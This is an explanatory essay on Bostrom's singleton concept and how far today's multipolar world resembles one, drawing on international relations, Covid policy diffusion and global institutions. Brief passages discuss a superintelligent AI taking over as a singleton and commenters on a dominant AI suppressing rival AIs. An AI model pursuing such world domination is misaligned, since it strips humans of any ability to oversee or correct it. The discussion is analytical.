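# Can a singleton be compared with today's multipolar world?

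## What is a singleton, and what is the dispute about?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. People who write about humanity's long-term future use it to distinguish futures in which one authority, or something that functions as one, ends up in charge from those in which several independent powers continue to coexist.

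Nobody has ever lived under a singleton that covered the Earth, so we have to infer what one would be like from something else. The obvious candidate is today's world, with its roughly two hundred states, few great powers and widely copied laws and policies. Some people think this world already resembles a singleton closely enough to learn from. Others think the comparison fails because today's world still has more than one government, whereas a singleton would leave people with no alternative.

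### The definition

Bostrom mentions that the agency at the top could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A body that is only formally the highest is therefore not a singleton. Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious efforts so far at limited forms of world government. But the United Nations cannot tax any country's citizens or move a border that a great power wants to keep, and it would probably not survive if its strongest members decided to break it up.

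A singleton also cannot have independent neighbours close enough to reach it, whether human colonies in space or aliens. A world government could therefore stop being a singleton because settlers on Mars declared independence, even though it kept the same army, tax office and control over everyone on Earth. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they were too far apart to affect one another.

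Bostrom's examples of a singleton include more than governments. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one. A superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) could also be one, provided that nothing else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. He also includes a human mind that runs on a computer, enhances itself to the same level and takes over the world.

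Two further examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same fundamental values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who holds them, as a single agency. Or a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers might spread by enforcing itself. Once enough people follow the code and can monitor each other well enough, holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everybody joins. If the code is also detailed enough to make world society act towards goals in a coordinated way, the result is a singleton.

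A singleton need not be uniform, either. It could contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could choose its goals through elections. A machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, so that people hardly noticed it day to day. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micro-management, though some would.

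According to Bostrom, all these cases have the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party acting for itself leaves all of them worse off and no common authority can stop it. The nuclear arms race is the standard case, and Bostrom recounts its early history in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). After the Second World War, many of the scientists who had built the American bomb favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then governments had taken control of nuclear policy from them. The Soviet Union exploded its own bomb four years after the American one, and the two sides' rivalry had left the world with some 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. There was no authority above both governments that could have told them to stop. A singleton would have that authority or, in the case of the shared moral code, its members would have reason to restrain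 themselves. Bostrom's other examples include a race to colonize space that uses up resources everyone might have shared, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards a bad outcome.

World government, then, is only one type of singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains the term as the idea of all humankind under one common political authority. The fit between the two ideas is looser than Bostrom makes it sound, because a world government could also fall short of being a singleton. Immanuel Kant is best known in this debate for fearing that a universal monarchy would be a tyranny, but he had a second worry, which was that laws lose their force as a government extends its range. A world government as feeble as that would hold the title without effective control of its domain. (Other definitions are in circulation too: on the one that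 the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives, humanity need only behave roughly like a coherent agent.)

The subject has practical importance if singletons are likely. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, a claim he calls the singleton hypothesis. He points to the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as surveillance and artificial intelligence that might let one agency gain and keep a lead. He also thinks that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that once formed it might be permanently stable. If he is right, people need to work out what a singleton would be like before they live in one.

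### Why one pole is not one government

Political scientists' terms for concentrated power are easy to confuse with Bostrom's. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) give the conventional definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their ends, and that excels in every component of capability (population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces, competent institutions). A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. These terms describe how resources and capabilities are distributed among states, whereas hegemony is a political relationship in which one state leads or controls others. A state can have far more resources than any other without having much control over others.

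Their figures for 2006 make the gap between resources and rule concrete. In that year the United States accounted for 46% of the world's military spending and 27.5% of its economic output at current prices, and scholars largely agreed that it was the only pole. It still collected no taxes from the people of China or Germany. Other powers, as Ikenberry and colleagues acknowledge, could contest American forces in or near their own homelands, especially where nuclear deterrence came into it. So the most lopsided distribution of power in modern history left the leading state without either of the powers in Bostrom's definition, at least over the world as a whole. (Whether the world still has one pole is another matter: Drezner, in *It's not a multipolar world*, wonders whether it is now a bipolar one with a much stronger American side, and RSIS's *Can America Embrace Multipolarity?* describes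 American foreign policy experts as deeply divided.)

A world can also be a singleton when power is spread evenly among states. If six equally strong states all followed Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, Bostrom would call their world a singleton, while someone who counted resources would call it multipolar.

The dispute depends on the number of independent agencies, which a count of poles does not measure. This report calls an agency at the top level an "alternative" if it is independent of the others and either people could live under it or it could resist, replace or outlast the others. A world with one pole can have many alternatives. New Zealand, for example, is not a pole, but no government sits above it, and people can and do move there to live under its laws.

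### The two arguments

The case for comparing a singleton with today's world is short:

1. Today's world shares the important features of a singleton.
2. If two world orders share the features that matter to a question, then what people know about one of them is evidence about the other.
3. So people can reason from today's world to a singleton.

The case against is about as short:

1. A singleton leaves no alternatives.
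2. Today's world leaves some.
3. Any number of alternatives above zero differs in kind from zero.
4. So today's world differs in kind from a singleton, and people cannot reason from one to the other.

Both arguments are reconstructions, though parts of them can be traced to actual writers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers argue that a world government already exists, or that one is taking shape in global capitalism, which would largely establish the first premise of the first argument. But the second argument, which draws a line between zero and everything above zero, should not be attributed to anyone in this form.

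The difficulty with the first argument is deciding which features are "important". Bostrom would resist the premise, at least on his own choice of the important feature. He describes the present world order as a "semi-anarchic default condition", with no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, particularly when states see vital security interests at stake. By that test, today's world lacks the one property that all singletons share. A defender of the comparison can reply that the right features depend on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a distant authority can govern well in places it barely understands may learn a lot from today's large states, and it is not obvious that the arms control record has any bearing on that.

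The second argument depends on its third premise, which can be read in two ways. The first reading is about classification. On Bostrom's definition, an independent colony within reach is enough to stop a world government from being a singleton, so zero really is special. But very little follows from this. If forty people on Mars declared independence from a government of ten billion, that government would no longer be a singleton, but everything anyone had learned about how it treats its citizens would still be just as valid. The argument needs the second, stronger reading to reach its conclusion, which is that the presence of an alternative changes how rulers behave or what happens when they fail. This is a claim about cause and effect, so no definition can settle it. It could be true of some alternatives and false of others, and it is unlikely to be true of the forty settlers.

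If the causal reading holds, it damages the first argument more than a missing item on a list of similarities would. Suppose that today's governments are tolerable partly because their citizens could leave, or because rivals would overtake a government that ruined its country. Then the familiar features of today's governments depend on alternatives and rivals that a singleton would remove. The LessWrong post *Singleton* uses the term in the narrower sense of a single world government, and sets the bar for an acceptable one at being at least as good as any developed democracy of today. That is a usable standard to aim at, but it would be a shaky reason to expect a world democracy to turn out like Denmark, because a world democracy would lack the neighbours that Denmark has.

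The closest thing to a live exchange on this point is also on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* is the edited transcript of a chat between two members of a local discussion group. The author worries that whoever is best at converting other values into economic value will outcompete everyone else, until only economic value remains. The blogger Scott Alexander had proposed a superintelligent AI as a "gardener" to keep such competition in check, and the author considers a world government the next best thing. The author argues that colonies should wait until one exists, because light-speed limits on communication would otherwise split humanity permanently into factions that nobody could govern together.

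The other speaker objects that competition keeps governments in working order, and that governments without foreign rivals will accumulate corruption and dysfunction, as large organizations generally do. The author offers hunter-gatherer bands as a counterexample, since these often stayed functional under pressure from their environment rather than from other bands. The other speaker grants that other kinds of pressure exist, but wants people to be very sure they have worked those out "before you quash all rivals". In this speaker's view, an organization without competitors decays until it is only just competent enough not to destroy itself, and then two simultaneous crises destroy it. The speaker would prefer a coordinating body above smaller states that keep competing fiercely, with luck only in economics, culture and sport.

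In the comments, a reader argues the opposite by imagining that no other government could compete with the United States through migration, trade or military threat. The reader doubts that the American government would be significantly different. The reader argues that military rivalry does not make it less corrupt and that it tries to keep migrants out rather than compete for them, so the forces that keep it stable must be internal, and a world government could rely on the same ones. The author disagrees. In a completely isolated United States, the individual states would have much less reason to take part in the union and much more reason to grab what they could, and in the long run the country would probably break up into smaller competing states. The author still thinks that a well-constructed world government could do without competitors, and claims only that the American government,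 as it is now built, could not.

The thought experiment is a well-designed test of the causal claim because it holds a government fixed and removes only its rivals. But it provides little evidence. Neither side offers a historical case, and they discuss slightly different outcomes. The reader is mostly concerned with whether rivals make a government less corrupt, while the author is concerned with whether the country would hold together. Both also compare the rivals the United States actually has with having none, and neither considers the smaller step in the third premise, from no alternatives to one.

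## Is being a singleton all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

Whether going from no alternatives to one ends a singleton depends on what makes a world order a singleton. On the strict reading, a world either is a singleton or is not, while on the graded reading it can be nearer to or further from being one. Writers on humanity's long-term future have used at least five tests for a singleton. Some suit the strict reading and others the graded one, and a world can pass one test while failing another.

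### The tests

The simplest test is to count the agencies at the highest level. Bostrom's definition starts from a single such agency, so a world with two fails the test just as completely as a world with two hundred. By this test, being a singleton is all-or-nothing.

Bostrom also lists two powers that such an agency would have, and these do come in degrees. A government can have effective control of its territory and still collect only 80% of the taxes it is owed. No ruler has ever eliminated the risk of overthrow, so it makes more sense to treat the ability to prevent "any" threat as a matter of probability. A regime with a 1% chance of falling in any given year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, those chances rise to about 90% and 37%. The threshold for calling a regime secure could be set at different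 points on this scale.

Permanence is a stricter test. Wikipedia's article on singletons describes an agency that permanently prevents threats to its supremacy. LessWrong's wiki entry has nearly the same wording without "permanently". Bostrom writes only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", which suggests that permanence isn't part of his definition. If a singleton had to be permanent, nobody could ever confirm that they lived in one. They could at most estimate the yearly risk of its collapse, which is again a matter of degree.

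Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* puts more weight on coordination than his earlier paper, which described the ability to solve major global coordination problems as something all singletons share. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes the book's definition of a singleton as a single global agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. "All major" sets a cut-off, but a world can solve only some of these problems, or solve one of them partly.

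It also matters which problems are on the list. In the comments on Grace's post, diegocaleiro suggests that a singleton might do nothing except hold evolutionary pressures in check, so that the most efficient groups don't crowd out everything else people value. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replies that a singleton with such a limited capacity would not be very important, and that he is not sure what it would mean. His doubt seems reasonable, since an agency that could stop every efficient group on Earth from outcompeting the rest could probably do much more.

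The loosest test, from the EA Forum's entry, is whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. The entry cites *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. "Roughly" makes this a matter of degree. The test is also about behaviour rather than power. Suppose a world parliament adopts a thirty-year climate plan, scraps it after the next election and adopts a different one after the election after that. This parliament would be the only agency at the highest level, but humanity under it would not behave much like a coherent agent.

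### Counting agencies is not counting governments

Counting agencies is only as precise a test as the definition of "agency", although it looks like the most precise of these tests. Bostrom uses the word broadly enough that many governments can together form one agency.

In his case of convergence, all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values and so form a singleton without any ruler. Shared values can turn several states into one agency only if the states want the same outcome for the world, so that each would be content to see another bring it about. In the sixteenth century, King Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, but each wanted it for himself, and they fought several wars over it. Two states that both value their own supremacy are in the same position.

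Governments that share a goal might still disagree about how to reach it. Two governments that both want to minimize deaths from disease, for example, could disagree about which of them should pay for a vaccine, or whether it works. Convergence is therefore a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much is enough for two hundred governments to count as one.

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code behaves differently, and a toy model helps to show why. Suppose that a state loses 2 units a year by following the code. Followers treat other followers better, which is worth 10 units to a state if everyone else follows the code and proportionally less if fewer do. If followers always recognize code-breakers, a state does better by joining once more than 20% of the others have joined. If a code-breaker passes for a follower half the time, it gets half the benefit without the loss, and joining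 is better only above 40%. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*bd*), where *c* is the loss from following the code, *b* is the benefit when everyone follows it, and *d* is the chance of recognizing a code-breaker. If code-breakers escape notice 90% of the time, the threshold is 200%, so the code can never become universal in this way.

On these assumptions, a half-adopted code is unstable, because followers drop out below the threshold and everyone joins above it. Adoption could therefore be close to all-or-nothing in practice, even though the share of followers is a matter of degree. For a universal code to make the world a singleton, Bostrom also requires it to be prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour towards goals at the level of world society. Nearly every state today respects the immunity of foreign diplomats, largely because it wants the same protection for its own, but nobody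 would call the world a singleton because of that. A code that also set how many missiles each state could build would come closer.

In the opposite case, a single agency contains a lot of variety. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry allows for diverse forms of organization within strict limits. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine might deliberately increase the diversity within its domain if that helped it achieve its goals. A world federation could therefore have two hundred member governments with different laws, and people could move between them much as Americans move from Vermont to Texas. None of these governments would be an alternative in the sense used here, because none would be independent at the top level.

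A constitution does not always show whether the members are really dependent. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. A world federation on that model would in practice have perhaps two hundred agencies at the top, although its constitution named only one.

Commenters under Grace's post discuss a similar question about machines. SteveG argues that even if one artificial intelligence ran the planet, somebody could still build another that survived modestly in some niche, perhaps unnoticed for thousands of years. To be the only one, the first machine would have to search out all such rivals, which could be quite involved. Sebastian_Hagen answers that the dominant machine would not need to be the only one. It could leave other intelligences alone as long as it limited how much power they could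 acquire. This seems consistent with Bostrom's definition, which requires a singleton to be supreme but not to be alone. It also means that an independent agent in a niche does not count as a second power unless it is strong enough to get out of the niche.

### How far today's world is from a singleton

Bostrom's fullest description of the present order is in his 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds. The paper is about the possibility that somebody invents a technology that destroys civilization by default. Bostrom argues that if such a technology is possible, the world is likely to suffer devastation unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

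- Limited policing: states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when states see vital security interests at stake.
- Diverse motives: people and states want many different things, many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

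In a footnote, Bostrom stresses that anarchy in this sense is a matter of degree. It exists "at the top", between states, and "at the bottom", where even very capable governments cannot prevent every murder. So although his definition of a singleton sounds the strictest, he describes the present world in terms of degree.

The features can change separately, and only the level of global governance corresponds closely to how near the world is to a singleton. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers review whatever it flags. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. If each of today's states built such a system for its own citizens, anarchy among individuals would almost disappear, but the world would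 have as many independent governments as before. Relations between them might even get worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

Motives could also change without any change in government. If everyone came to share the same fundamental values, the world would lose the third feature and become a singleton by convergence.

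The record of global governance is mixed. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and other efforts against their spread. But decades of attempts at disarmament reduced the risk only to a limited extent, although both superpowers accepted that the danger was real and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by getting rid of all or most of their weapons. A yes-or-no answer to whether the world can solve coordination problems would hide the fact that these two governments could cooperate to keep nuclear weapons from other states but couldn't agree to give up their own.

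Bostrom's own requirement for safety also demands less than solving every major problem. The world would need to be able to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development of the most dangerous technologies, and manage the worst cases of overuse of shared resources. It would not need to make states cooperate on much else. He adds that one superpower could, in theory, provide this capacity if it were dominant enough to impose a plan on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency.

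Such a superpower would be hard to classify on the strict reading. Other governments would normally tax, legislate and sign treaties as they pleased, but in an emergency they would have to obey it. One could say that the world was a singleton all along, because the power existed even when unused, or that it became one only when the superpower gave its first order. The case is easier to describe on the graded reading, since the world would be close to a singleton on matters of survival while being far from one on tax.

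### A weaker notion without permanence

A 2026 LessWrong post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that competition favours minds that pursue intelligence itself over minds with arbitrary goals. A commenter objects that a singleton might end such competition, and that forming one may not be very hard, since the largest fairly coherent organizations on Earth seem to have controlled a growing share of its resources over time. A defender of the post's argument replies that the word "singleton" carries an unstated assumption that the agent is eternal, unchanging and perfectly stable. They propose a weaker notion, the "Lonelyton", for a world order in which a single highest-level agency effectively controls its domain.

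The defender thinks that Lonelytons have already existed "relative to smaller worlds", and lists Rome, the Khanate, the Aztec Empire, Uruk, Calvin's Geneva, the British Empire and the Atlantic order after the Cold War. None of them escaped the pressure to adapt. The British Empire, for instance, helped produce the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated and broke up, and its parts kept competing.

The complaint about permanence is fair against Wikipedia's wording but not against Bostrom's. The proposal drops both permanence and the ability to prevent threats to the agency's supremacy. The remaining definition comes close to describing any functioning state, such as Japan, which has a single highest authority with effective control over the country.

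Whether a state counts as a Lonelyton then depends on where its "smaller world" ends. If it ends at the border, every functioning state is a Lonelyton and the list could have had hundreds of entries. Bostrom's treatment of space colonies suggests a better rule, that a domain includes everyone who can reach it. Most of the list fails by that rule. Calvin's Geneva had the Duchy of Savoy nearby, and the British Empire faced France, Russia and later Germany. The proposal still helps to separate being the only agency at the top from staying there, since an agency could hold that position for a century and then collapse.

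### Five cases

The table applies the tests to five cases, taking the whole Earth as the domain. The three superstates resemble those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They have the same institutions and much the same ideology, each is hostile to the others, and none can conquer the rest. The world federation has the only army, can levy taxes, and leaves most other laws to its members.

| Case | One agency at the top? | Prevents threats and controls the domain? | Solves major coordination problems? | Behaves roughly like one agent? | Permanent? |
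|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's world | No | No agency does | Some of them, partly | Rarely | No sign of it |
| United States, 1945–49 | No | Only at home | No | No | No, the monopoly lasted four years |
| Rome at its height | No, Parthia was within reach | Mostly, inside its frontiers | Only among its provinces | Only the empire itself, between civil wars | No |
| Three hostile, identical superstates | No, three | Each at home, none over the others | No | No | Possibly |
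| World federation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Depends on its politics | Not necessarily |

The American case is the most disputed because it concerns something that did not happen. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the years from 1945 to 1949 as an opportunity for the United States to make itself an unchallengeable global government. One option discussed at the time was to build up a nuclear arsenal, threaten to use it, and carry out the threat if necessary. *Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter summary of Bostrom's book of the same name on a readers' blog, reports his view that the United States held back because the moral, economic, political and human toll of a nuclear war of conquest was too high.

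Bostrom calls the American position a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace summarizes as a large enough lead, in technology and otherwise, for complete world domination. A state can have this advantage without being a singleton. The Soviet Union went on governing itself and built a bomb, so there were still at least two agencies at the top.

Commenters under Grace's post disagree about whether the advantage was decisive. JoshuaFox thinks that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly built more. Lumifer doubts it. He points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that it had good air defences by 1945. He adds that an attack might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Another commenter says that keeping control would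 have been very hard. As Lumifer himself says, none of them can test these claims. But the Soviet recovery from the German invasion makes it hard to be confident that a handful of bombs would have been enough. The comment about keeping control also shows a difference between the tests, because a country might be strong enough to conquer every rival once and still be unable to stop new ones from emerging.

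The lead might also have failed to make the United States behave like a single agent because of power struggles within it. The blog summary quotes Bostrom's warning that people about to seize power have to worry about a smaller group of insiders overthrowing them. For example, a general who had just conquered the world for a president might wonder why the president should stay in charge.

The three superstates are the clearest example of a world that is uniform but not unified. Someone who travelled between them would find the same slogans, police and rations, and might reasonably conclude that there was nowhere better to go. But the states cannot stop their own arms race, which is the one thing that any singleton should be able to do. Their stalemate might also last forever, so a world could be permanently stuck without being a singleton. The federation, by contrast, would be a singleton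 from the day it took control of the last independent army, but it might break up after thirty years.

### When one more agency settles the matter

On the strict reading, the objection that even one alternative makes a world different in kind is true by definition. A world with a second independent agency at the top level is not a singleton, however small that agency is and however badly it treats its own people.

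Even so, somebody applying the strict definition has to decide what counts as independent, and that is a judgement about power, which is a matter of degree. The forty settlers on Mars who declare independence from a government of ten billion are a second power if they could hold out against anything it sent. If the government could retake the colony within a week but chooses not to, they look more like the machine in its niche. Other colonies might have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of holding out, and the strict reading needs a cut-off somewhere along that range.

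On the graded reading, the objection is not true by definition. Suppose the world federation covers everyone except the fifty thousand people on one island, which has no army but which the federation has no practical way to subdue. This world falls short of a singleton, but the federation's control of taxes, weapons and territory makes it much closer to one than to today's world. Someone who thinks the island is decisive would have to explain what the federation's rulers do differently because it is there.

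## In what ways does today's world resemble a singleton?

There are four main explanations for how today's two hundred governments could leave people with about as little choice as a singleton would: governments copy each other's rules, global institutions already govern, rivalry between states keeps everyone from changing course, and closed borders stop most people from using the alternatives that exist.

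### Rules that converge without a world government

In a 2020 blog post, *The World Forager Elite*, the economist Robin Hanson asks why most countries regulated nuclear power and aviation in the same way as the United States. If reluctance and regulation held these technologies back in the United States, competing countries should have been keener to develop what the Americans gave up.

Hanson allows that nuclear power may be a special case. The technology is close to that of nuclear weapons, so the major powers may have pressured other countries, and few countries could build a large enough industry. But these reasons don't apply to the radio spectrum. Drawing on Thomas Hazlett's work, Hanson says that the United States at first treated frequencies roughly as property. Herbert Hoover then deliberately broke that system so that he could offer nationalization as the cure and gain political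 power. Nearly every other country copied the American approach and kept it for decades. Hanson sees the same pattern in aircraft rules, insider trading laws, obstacles to public prediction markets (where people bet on future events), and the rejection of human cloning, which many people had expected China to defy.

Hanson attributes the similarity of policies across countries to a shared elite culture. In his account, elites around the world talk until they reach a consensus, then press the authorities to follow it. Regulators go along because they would be blamed far more for a failure if they had done something unusual. Hanson compares this to a band of hunter-gatherers, who gossip about a problem until they agree and then all do the same thing, because anyone who refuses loses status. Nobody is in command, although some people have much more influence than others. Experts take part, but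 elites often overrule them or pick out the dissenting experts they prefer. As a result, policy varies much more over time than from place to place. Hanson doubts that this description fits earlier centuries nearly as well. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with him, lists among his main ideas that a world monoculture is a historical anomaly.

Hanson's explanation is close to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. It also fits the start of the Covid pandemic, Hanson's most dramatic example. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) tracked closures and restrictions in around 190 countries on an index from 0 to 100. At the beginning of March 2020, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25. By the end of the month, 90% scored between 45 and 95, although most had not yet recorded a Covid death. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical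 interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) studied the OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, and found that other countries' policies strongly influenced each government's own. The more democratic governments reacted more slowly but were more sensitive to what other countries did.

Governments can copy each other without being under common control, though. *The value conflict between freedom and security*, a paper on why Covid policies varied, lists four mechanisms that researchers use to explain how policies spread. Only one of them, coercion, requires somebody in control, because a stronger party forces the government to adopt the policy. Under the other three, a government might copy a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere (learning), because it would otherwise lose business (competition), or because that is what respectable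 governments do (emulation).

Hanson argues that regulators mainly emulate one another. He rejects the idea that they are simply adopting the best policy, because the usual policies often look wrong on close inspection and because regulators changed course together without strong new evidence. If evidence were driving them, they should have moved at different times. This argument seems too quick in the case of Covid. News from Wuhan and northern Italy reached every health ministry at about the same time, and a government with no deaths could sensibly act before the virus arrived. A well-informed neighbour's decision to lock down is also evidence. Researchers have rarely looked at how much evidence matters. *Policy diffusion theory, evidence-informed public health, and public health political science*, a review of 39 studies, found only five that discussed scientific evidence.

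After the first lockdowns, governments acted less as if they were under common control. Phillips and colleagues found that the middle half of countries lay within 17 points of each other at the beginning of April, but within 30 points by mid-June. Early that summer only 5% of European countries had a compulsory stay-at-home order or curfew anywhere on their territory, while from July to October around 60% of countries in the Americas did. The Philippines imposed its first order at 19 cases a day and its third at about 2,500, while in Australia the figure fell from 330 to 5. The World Health Organization did not succeed in steering governments either. In April 2020 it told countries with widespread restrictions that they urgently needed to plan a way out. Almost 70% of countries had compulsory orders or curfews at the time, and about half had them in early 2021.

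Sweden never joined the lockdown consensus. According to *The Swedish COVID-19 approach*, the country banned most public events but otherwise relied largely on voluntary changes in behaviour, and it kept its primary schools open throughout. Many scientists criticized this, but no one outside Sweden had the power to close its schools.

Sweden also gave other countries a comparison for their own policies, although people still disagree about the result. *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* puts Sweden's Covid deaths per head in the spring of 2020 at ten times those of Finland and Norway. *The unseen toll* concludes that the lack of a mandatory lockdown led to more excess deaths. But *Public health authorities in Germany during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* cites figures on which Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess mortality in Europe by mid-2023. The last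 two findings could both be true, since Sweden might have done better than Germany but worse than it would have with a lockdown. If every country had followed the same policy, people would have had much less evidence to argue from.

Some of Hanson's other examples are also less uniform than he suggests. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Hanson wrote that authorities everywhere had rejected challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, but British researchers ran one for Covid in 2021. Iran lets people sell their kidneys, which almost every other country forbids.

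Hanson could reply that a tendency can have a few exceptions, and I think he would be right. His more important evidence is that countries have apparently given up technologies, such as human cloning, that could have put them ahead of their rivals. That looks like a singleton's ability to solve coordination problems. However, it isn't clear that a country would gain much over its rivals by cloning people. When the advantage was obvious, as with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built their own within twenty years of the United States.

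War might also have made governments alike, though less directly. Hanson (2026) argues in *Why Excess Regulation?* that war favoured large states that could tax and conscript. These states merged local cultures into national ones to win support for their wars, and people who feel that they belong to one community tend to regulate each other. Hanson is explaining why states regulate so much, not why they regulate alike, but similar pressures would tend to produce similar states. If so, part of the resemblance between today's governments comes from centuries of military rivalry, which a singleton would not have.

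### Institutions that already govern

Shared habits are a loose kind of government, but Colomer (2014) claims in *How Global Institutions Rule the World* that a world government already exists. He says the world's rulers are a few dozen bureaus, funds, banks, courts and other bodies, including the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He describes the G-8, in which the leaders of the largest economies met, as the closest thing to a world government there has ever been. The G-8 and the wider G-20 have no permanent administration. They act through their member states and the other global institutions, whose heads attend their summits.

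Colomer concedes that no central body can raise taxes directly or keep its own powerful army. But he thinks this is the wrong test, because it takes the sovereign state as the model for all government. The sovereign state is only about three hundred years old and mostly Western European, and people have also lived under cities, empires and federations. He cites several researchers who extrapolated the growth of governments and found a 50% chance of a single world government only by some date between 2200 and 4300. Colomer thinks they were looking for the wrong thing, because different public goods need governing on different scales, and some are already governed globally.

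Colomer's argument is most convincing for what he calls network goods, such as the calendar, weights and measures, or the postal system. These become more useful to each user as more people use them, so states have little reason to fight over them, and a small professional office can manage them. Harder problems need other decision-making rules. Colomer blames the failure of the League of Nations largely on its unanimity rule, and he says that the World Trade Organization (WTO), which in practice also needs unanimity, has been almost paralysed for decades. The IMF and the World Bank give some countries more votes than others, and he considers them much more effective.

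For a weak country, these institutions can look much like a government. When Greece ran out of money in 2010, the IMF and Greece's European creditors lent it more on conditions that included raising taxes and cutting pensions. Greece could have refused only by defaulting. A body that can in effect set a country's tax rates has something close to one of the powers in Bostrom's definition, even if the country's own officials collect the money.

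A great power is in a very different position. The IMF's most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has more than 15%, so it can block them alone. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. From December 2019 the WTO's appeals body could not hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

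The G-8 is an even more awkward example for Colomer. The cover of his book shows the group's leaders at Camp David in 2012, including the Russian prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev. By the time the book came out in November 2014, Russia had annexed Crimea and the other members had suspended it from the group. The suspension was a real punishment, but Crimea remained under Russian control. A government that loses one of its provinces faces a civil war or a secession, whereas the G-8 continued without Russia as the G-7.

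National governments can't always control their most powerful subjects either, but a working one can usually arrest a rich man who seizes his neighbour's land. If it regularly had to ask his permission first, people would doubt that it was governing him.

The system might also break up. Colomer describes an earlier globalization, at the beginning of the twentieth century, when a Londoner could order goods from all over the world by telephone and travel without a passport. The First World War and what followed destroyed it. He thinks better institutions make the present version more stable, but Quah (2024) argues that economic considerations are now also helping to fragment the world order, because many countries no longer see economic integration as clearly good for them.

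A network of institutions could still be a singleton if it acted as a single agency and could overrule its strongest members. Today's network can't overrule its strongest members, which is a problem for Colomer's claim.

### Stuck through rivalry

A common objection to world government is that a bad one might last forever. Some effective altruists have discussed an argument that turns this objection around. The argument goes like this:

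1. States compete for resources and power, and a state that stops competing is likely to end up conquered or powerless.
2. So states keep arming themselves, although this is costly and each state's weapons make the others less secure.
3. A stronger international power could guarantee everyone's security and end the competition, but no powerful state would hand over its power to create one.
4. So the world is already in lock-in, meaning that this feature of it has become very hard to change for a very long time.

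If this is right, a world government could only replace one form of lock-in with another, not introduce it. On this argument, states can change people's values over time, but how states behave towards each other is fixed. Somebody could accept all four steps and still prefer treaties to a campaign for world government, because they think the campaign would probably fail and that nobody can predict what would happen if it succeeded.

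The argument's weak point is its assumption that rivalry is stable enough to last. A commenter on *multilateral lock in*, a post that makes a similar case, points out that the countries of Europe fought each other for centuries and now mostly cooperate in the European Union. The commenter thinks that particular rivalries usually turn into something else, and asks what would keep one going indefinitely. It is easier to imagine how a global autocracy could last, since it could use advanced surveillance and carefully control who succeeds to power.

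The European example has limits. European Union members stopped preparing for war with each other, but they kept their own armies, and for much of that time they relied on American protection against the Soviet Union. The rivalry had partly moved from individual states to larger blocs. Still, France and Germany gave up some of their power to common institutions, which counts against the third step.

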